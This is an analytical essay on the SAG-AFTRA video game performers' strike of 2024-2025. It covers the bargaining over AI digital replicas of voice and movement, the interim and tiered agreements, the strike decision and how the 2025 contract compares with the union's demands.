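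OpenAI denied copying Johansson's voice. In OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had cast another actress as the ChatGPT voice Sky before approaching Johansson and had never intended Sky to sound like her. The actress's agent said in The Spokesman-Review's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson to her client. Reporters who heard the actress's original voice test thought her natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

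If that account is right, the case illustrates Elmaleh's fear, but the rule she wanted would not have applied, because OpenAI hired a person and no one prompted a system with Johansson's name. The union's proposal would also not have covered a prompt that described a voice in detail without naming anyone.

### The demand the union dropped

By mid-2024 the union no longer made its 2023 demand for consent and payment for AI training a condition for a deal. Crabtree-Ireland told GamesIndustry.biz that limits on training data had been a difficult area in the talks, "but that's not what we're fighting over". He said the union was not trying to stop the companies from competing with AI developers outside the bargaining group. The remaining dispute was over control of how a company used AI to exploit a performer's work in later projects.

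This was a substantial concession. Cooling had said the companies wanted to keep using "the most advanced technology", and a limit on training could have affected every generative tool they built. Without that limit, a company could train a general system on performers' recordings and owe them nothing for the training itself. For synthetic characters with no link to a particular performer, the union asked only for a report within 90 days of a game's completion, so that it could see how much work its members were losing. The companies offered to give notice when they intended to use a synthetic voice in a released game, and to bargain over any "appropriate considerations".

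Dropping the training demand made the definition of a digital replica more important, especially for movement. Brian Smith, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Parvini that a studio could train a system on motion capture from an earlier game and use the patterns to generate new movement. The union's interim contract requires consent for a replica that blends several performers, but only notice for other generated material that would replace human work. It doesn't clearly distinguish a blend of fifty performers from a system trained on all fifty. The companies' definition would have left both unprotected.

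## Why was the strike called in July 2024?

For ten months after the September 2023 vote, the union tried to get a contract by threatening to strike rather than striking. Around the end of May 2024, Elmaleh told GamesIndustry.biz that the pressure of the authorization had "yielded more results". She also said that if the proposals going back and forth began to look alike, and each round brought smaller changes, the union would have to ask whether that pressure was still moving it toward a deal.

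The clearest movement was on pay. The first two raises in the companies' September 2023 offer compounded to 9.2%, against 15.4% in the union's proposal. The SAG-AFTRA interim agreement had raises of 7% and 7.64%, which compound to 15.17%, the same as the first raise in the contract that members ratified a year later. Since the companies said in July 2024 that they had settled wages, they had probably accepted this figure by then. The strike authorization vote may have helped, but the film and television strike also ended in those months, so the change can't be attributed to the vote alone.

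### Ten months of warnings

As voting closed, the union stopped extending the expired IMA day by day. According to the interim agreement, the extension ended on September 25, 2023. This probably removed a legal obstacle to a strike, but performers kept working under the old terms.

The last bargaining sessions with known dates are the three days that ended on September 28. GamesIndustry.biz wrote that dialogue reached "a bit of a dead end" soon after the vote, but also mentioned several rounds of bargaining. Crabtree-Ireland told the site that the two sides had exchanged proposals on AI over the previous couple of months, which suggests April and May 2024. On July 20 the union said that negotiations were continuing. It is unclear how often the sides met between September and July, or whether they met at all that winter. Lawyers carried the proposals, so the two committees could exchange them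 without meeting.

In March 2024, at the South by Southwest festival, Crabtree-Ireland put the odds of a strike at "50-50" or more and said it could come in "the next four to six weeks", according to The A.V. Club's *Video game actor strike "likely" happening soon, SAG-AFTRA says*. Later that month, Elmaleh told GamesBeat that the talks were "certainly at a standstill" and that the union would have to act if there was no more movement. Six weeks passed without a strike. In the GamesIndustry.biz interview, Crabtree-Ireland gave a new forecast of 30 to 60 days, and the strike came near the end of that period.

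Crabtree-Ireland would help decide whether to strike, so his predictions were also warnings. The first passed without a strike, which may have made the companies less afraid of the second. He said the union had delayed because it wanted to exhaust every other option first.

He also said he could not understand the companies' resistance. Since the film strike, the union had obtained AI protections from the major record labels and television animation companies without striking. Several of the game companies shared parent companies with studios that had accepted such terms for film and television. These agreements are a fair challenge to any claim that AI protections were unacceptable in principle, but they don't show that the same clauses would fit games, where one person's movements can be used for dozens of characters. Elmaleh acknowledged this difference, telling GamesBeat that the film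 negotiators had relied on her colleague Zeke Alton for their AI proposals, but that her committee had insisted on "special accommodations" where game work differed.

### Agreements with other employers

While the main talks stalled, the union secured AI terms in other agreements, including one with Replica Studios in January 2024 that angered some members because it came as a surprise. Elmaleh told GamesBeat that the trouble was "just the communication around it". The union then gave members the full agreement and answered their questions, and she stressed that her committee of working game performers had deliberated on the terms. She said the controversy did not keep growing after that, which reassured her that the contract was reasonable.

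That reading is generous, because people can stop protesting without being persuaded. The agreement was also a limited precedent, because it covered voices, while the hardest question in the main talks was about movement. Replica sold voice technology, so it had more reason than a game publisher to want the union's approval.

The Tiered-Budget Independent Interactive Media Agreement, which the union introduced in February 2024, was closer to the contract under negotiation. It covered games costing between $250,000 and $15 million, in three tiers with different session rates. An earlier low-budget contract, from 2016, covered games costing up to $1.5 million. SAG-AFTRA (2024) told members that the new agreement required informed consent and payment for digital replicas. The agreement also included secondary payments for games that sold well, a form of the sales-based pay that the union had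 failed to win from the large companies in its 2016 strike.

The union meant the contract partly to show that its demands were "entirely reasonable, achievable and implementable", as Crabtree-Ireland and Elmaleh told members in *New Tiered Agreement Opens Up Possibilities for Game Developers and Performers*. They acknowledged that the large companies had resisted those demands. They also asked members to tell independent developers about the contract, since each developer who signed would turn a non-union job into a union one.

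The third kind of contract, the interim agreement, let producers of larger games hire union performers during the strike. Each agreement covered one game, excluding later expansions and downloadable content, and required the producer to accept the union's AI rules. Once members ratified a new IMA, its terms would replace the interim ones, so a studio that signed early would not be permanently bound to stricter rules than its competitors. The union could cancel the agreement for serious breaches without going to arbitration first. A similar interim contract covered localization.

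These contracts helped the union because members could keep some income during a strike, and companies that refused the terms would see other producers hiring the same actors. By the spring of 2025, producers had signed more than 170 games to interim agreements, according to Aftermath's *SAG-AFTRA Performers ‘Optimistic’ Despite Games Like Genshin Impact Replacing Striking Voice Actors*.

The signatures show that many producers were willing to accept the AI terms. They are weaker evidence of how the terms work in practice, because a producer with no plans to use replicas gives up very little by promising to ask permission first. A small studio with one game also has less to lose than a publisher with twenty years of recordings and several franchises. A count of how many of these games had used a replica, paid for it and reported the use would be better evidence.

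The union has kept adding separate contracts for particular kinds of work. The most recent covers prototypes and sizzle reels, as Kerr (2026) reported in November 2026 in *SAG-AFTRA debuts new media agreement covering early prototypes and sizzle reels*. That alone does not establish that the contract has the same AI terms.

### The decision

On July 20, 2024, the National Board met by videoconference and voted unanimously to let Crabtree-Ireland call a strike whenever he chose. SAG-AFTRA said afterward that the parties were still negotiating but remained "far apart" on AI. Crabtree-Ireland warned that time was running out but gave the companies no public deadline.

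Five days later Crabtree-Ireland called the strike, effective at 12:01 a.m. on July 26. The formal order, SAG-AFTRA's *Interactive Media Agreement (Video Games)* (2024), says he acted on the negotiating committee's "unanimous advice and counsel". The board's announcement had required the committee's "advice and consent". The difference could have mattered if the committee had been divided, because "consent" implied that it could veto a strike.

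Members voted only once, to authorize a strike, ten months before it was called. Union officers acted on that authorization in July, after a further round of bargaining that most of those voters had not seen. SAG-AFTRA's press release, *A.I. Protections Remain the Sticking Point*, refers to "today's vote to strike", which could give the impression that members had voted again.

The order stopped work under the IMA, the union's localization contract and the older low-budget contract, so small producers who wanted union actors had to move to the newer agreements with AI protections. Members could not audition for, perform in or promote struck games, and they could not give new permission for digital replicas to be created or used. The union had no contract term that suspended permission members had already given, and it was bargaining for one, among other things.

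Elmaleh spent the first day of the strike at San Diego Comic-Con, on a panel with the performers Ashly Burch, Shannon Woodward and Noshir Dalal. The strike order exempted the convention from its ban on promotion because the strike and the convention were so close together.

### How close were the two sides?

Cooling, speaking for the companies, said the two sides were "so close to a deal" and had found common ground on 24 of 25 proposals. Elmaleh said eighteen months of talks had shown that the companies wanted "flagrant exploitation". PocketGamer.biz carried both statements.

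The union did not dispute that most of the contract was finished. Besides the raises, its interim agreement includes the on-camera rest breaks, set medics and limits on audition stunts that the union had sought in 2023. All three are in the 2025 contract. The interim agreement also raises employers' health and retirement contributions from 15.5% to 17% of pay, which is also the rate in the 2025 contract. The interim agreement has no new limit on vocally stressful work, so the union had apparently dropped or postponed that demand.

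But the companies' count gives every proposal equal weight. The interim agreement raises the daily meal allowance on overnight locations from $48.40 to $60. If the parties had settled that as a separate proposal, it would count as much as all the rules on AI. The AI proposal itself contained several disputes, including who counted as a performer, what consent covered and what happened to replicas in a strike. It also affected the value of the other 24, because a higher session fee and a medic on set are worth little to a performer the studio no longer needs to call in.

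The later history suggests that the last item on the list was not minor, although a count alone could mislead in either direction. The two sides needed almost eleven more months to reach a tentative agreement, which Graphic Policy's *The SAG-AFTRA National Board Approves the Interactive Media Agreement* (2025) dates to June 9, 2025. The strike may have hardened positions and prolonged the talks, but it is still hard to describe the two sides as close when they spent most of a year on a single subject.

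"Flagrant exploitation" is also a poor description of the companies' offer. They had already agreed to consent and minimum payments for some voice replicas, and Crabtree-Ireland had told GamesIndustry.biz that they accepted "many, if not all" of the protections the union wanted. He objected that they would not extend those protections to all members. Elmaleh used the word "exploitation" broadly. At the press conference announcing the strike, according to SAG-AFTRA, she said that anyone whose performance a company replicates deserves information, a choice and proper pay, and that "anything less is exploitation". By that standard, an offer that protected most performers but left out a few would still be exploitation. Her position makes sense for a union officer who represents those few, but it does not show that the companies were bargaining in bad faith.

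### How the 2025 contract compares

Fuster (2025) reported in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike* that members ratified the new IMA in July 2025, with 95.04% in favor, after a 320-day strike. The strike seems to have gained little on pay. The first raise of 15.17% matches the 2024 interim agreement, and Technology Law's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* lists further raises of 3% in November of 2025, 2026 and 2027. The first raise took effect only on ratification, so performers did not get the back pay the union had wanted in 2023. Elmaleh later described the raises as crucial for keeping up with inflation, in America's Work Force Union Podcast's *SAG-AFTRA's Sarah Elmaleh on AI, wages and safety in video games*. Scale nearly kept up between November 2020 and November 2025, rising 22.2% while consumer prices rose 24.6%,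 which left a session at scale worth about 2% less.

Movement performers got less than the union had demanded in July 2024. The contract protects a visual replica only in scripted cinematic scenes, not in the movement players see during ordinary play. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA’s New Video Game Agreement* (2025) adds that any replica must be "objectively identifiable" as a specific performer, a phrase the contract does not clearly define. This test is much nearer to the companies' position than to the union's original definition, which had no such requirement. Movement performers did gain a secondary payment when a company reuses their visual performances in another project, according to JikGuard's *SAG-AFTRA proposed AI protections will let performers send their digital replicas* (2025). The union had proposed that payment to help keep AI from displacing them entirely. It compensates them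 for some reuse, but they did not get the general right to refuse that the union had sought.

The union did better on consent and strikes. Companies must describe the intended use of a replica in reasonably specific terms and get separate written consent. Within 90 days of a game's release, they must also report how they used the replica and calculated the pay. In July 2024 they had agreed only to discuss whether tracking was feasible. The companies kept an exception for preproduction work on a franchise that has already engaged the performer. According to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025), a strike now suspends consent to new replica work, except for voices already built into a game to generate dialogue during play. In 2024 the companies would have suspended consent only for games that entered production after the union gave notice. As late as May 2025 they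 also wanted performers who withdrew a replica during a strike to pay back money they had already received for it. TheWrap's *Video Game Companies Send ‘Last, Best and Final’ Counteroffer to SAG-AFTRA* reported that the companies dropped that condition in their final offer. These gains came during the strike, which is reasonable evidence that it had some effect, though nobody can know what a few more months of ordinary bargaining would have produced.

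### The complaint that the union waited too long

Holding out hurt performers first, and some voice actors complained that the union was prolonging the dispute to their detriment. Nine months into the strike, *Divide among voice actors deepens as strike continues and tempers flare* (Wutz, 2025) described strong emotions on both sides. Jennifer Hale, who had once helped Elmaleh find an agent, apologized on May 1, 2025 for losing her temper at a meeting about the strike. She wrote that "our entire ecosystem is hurting" and that others were struggling to provide for their families. Aftermath reported that in March alone, producers had replaced one striking actor in *Genshin Impact* and two in *Zenless Zone Zero*.

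The critics had a reasonable case on money. From November 2024, a session at scale paid about $1,102 under an interim agreement and $957 under the old contract. Actors whose usual employers would not sign an interim agreement missed the raise, and often the session, over terms unrelated to wages. Voice actors could also point out that the two sides had agreed on a price for voice replicas before the strike, and that much of the remaining dispute was about movement performance.

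On the day the strike was called, Elmaleh gave the union's answer: "we will not leave any of our members behind." The union was asking voice actors to make sacrifices for their colleagues, as unions ordinarily do. It could also argue that striking served voice actors' own interests, because the companies' definition of a replica threatened to exclude disguised and character voices. Accepting the 2024 offer might have left many voice actors unprotected too. After ratification, the union's president, Fran Drescher, said that members' solidarity had provided "the necessary leverage" for the deal's gains. Her argument is stronger for the rules on strikes and reporting than for the rules on coverage, because the union eventually accepted a recognizability test for voices as well as for movement.
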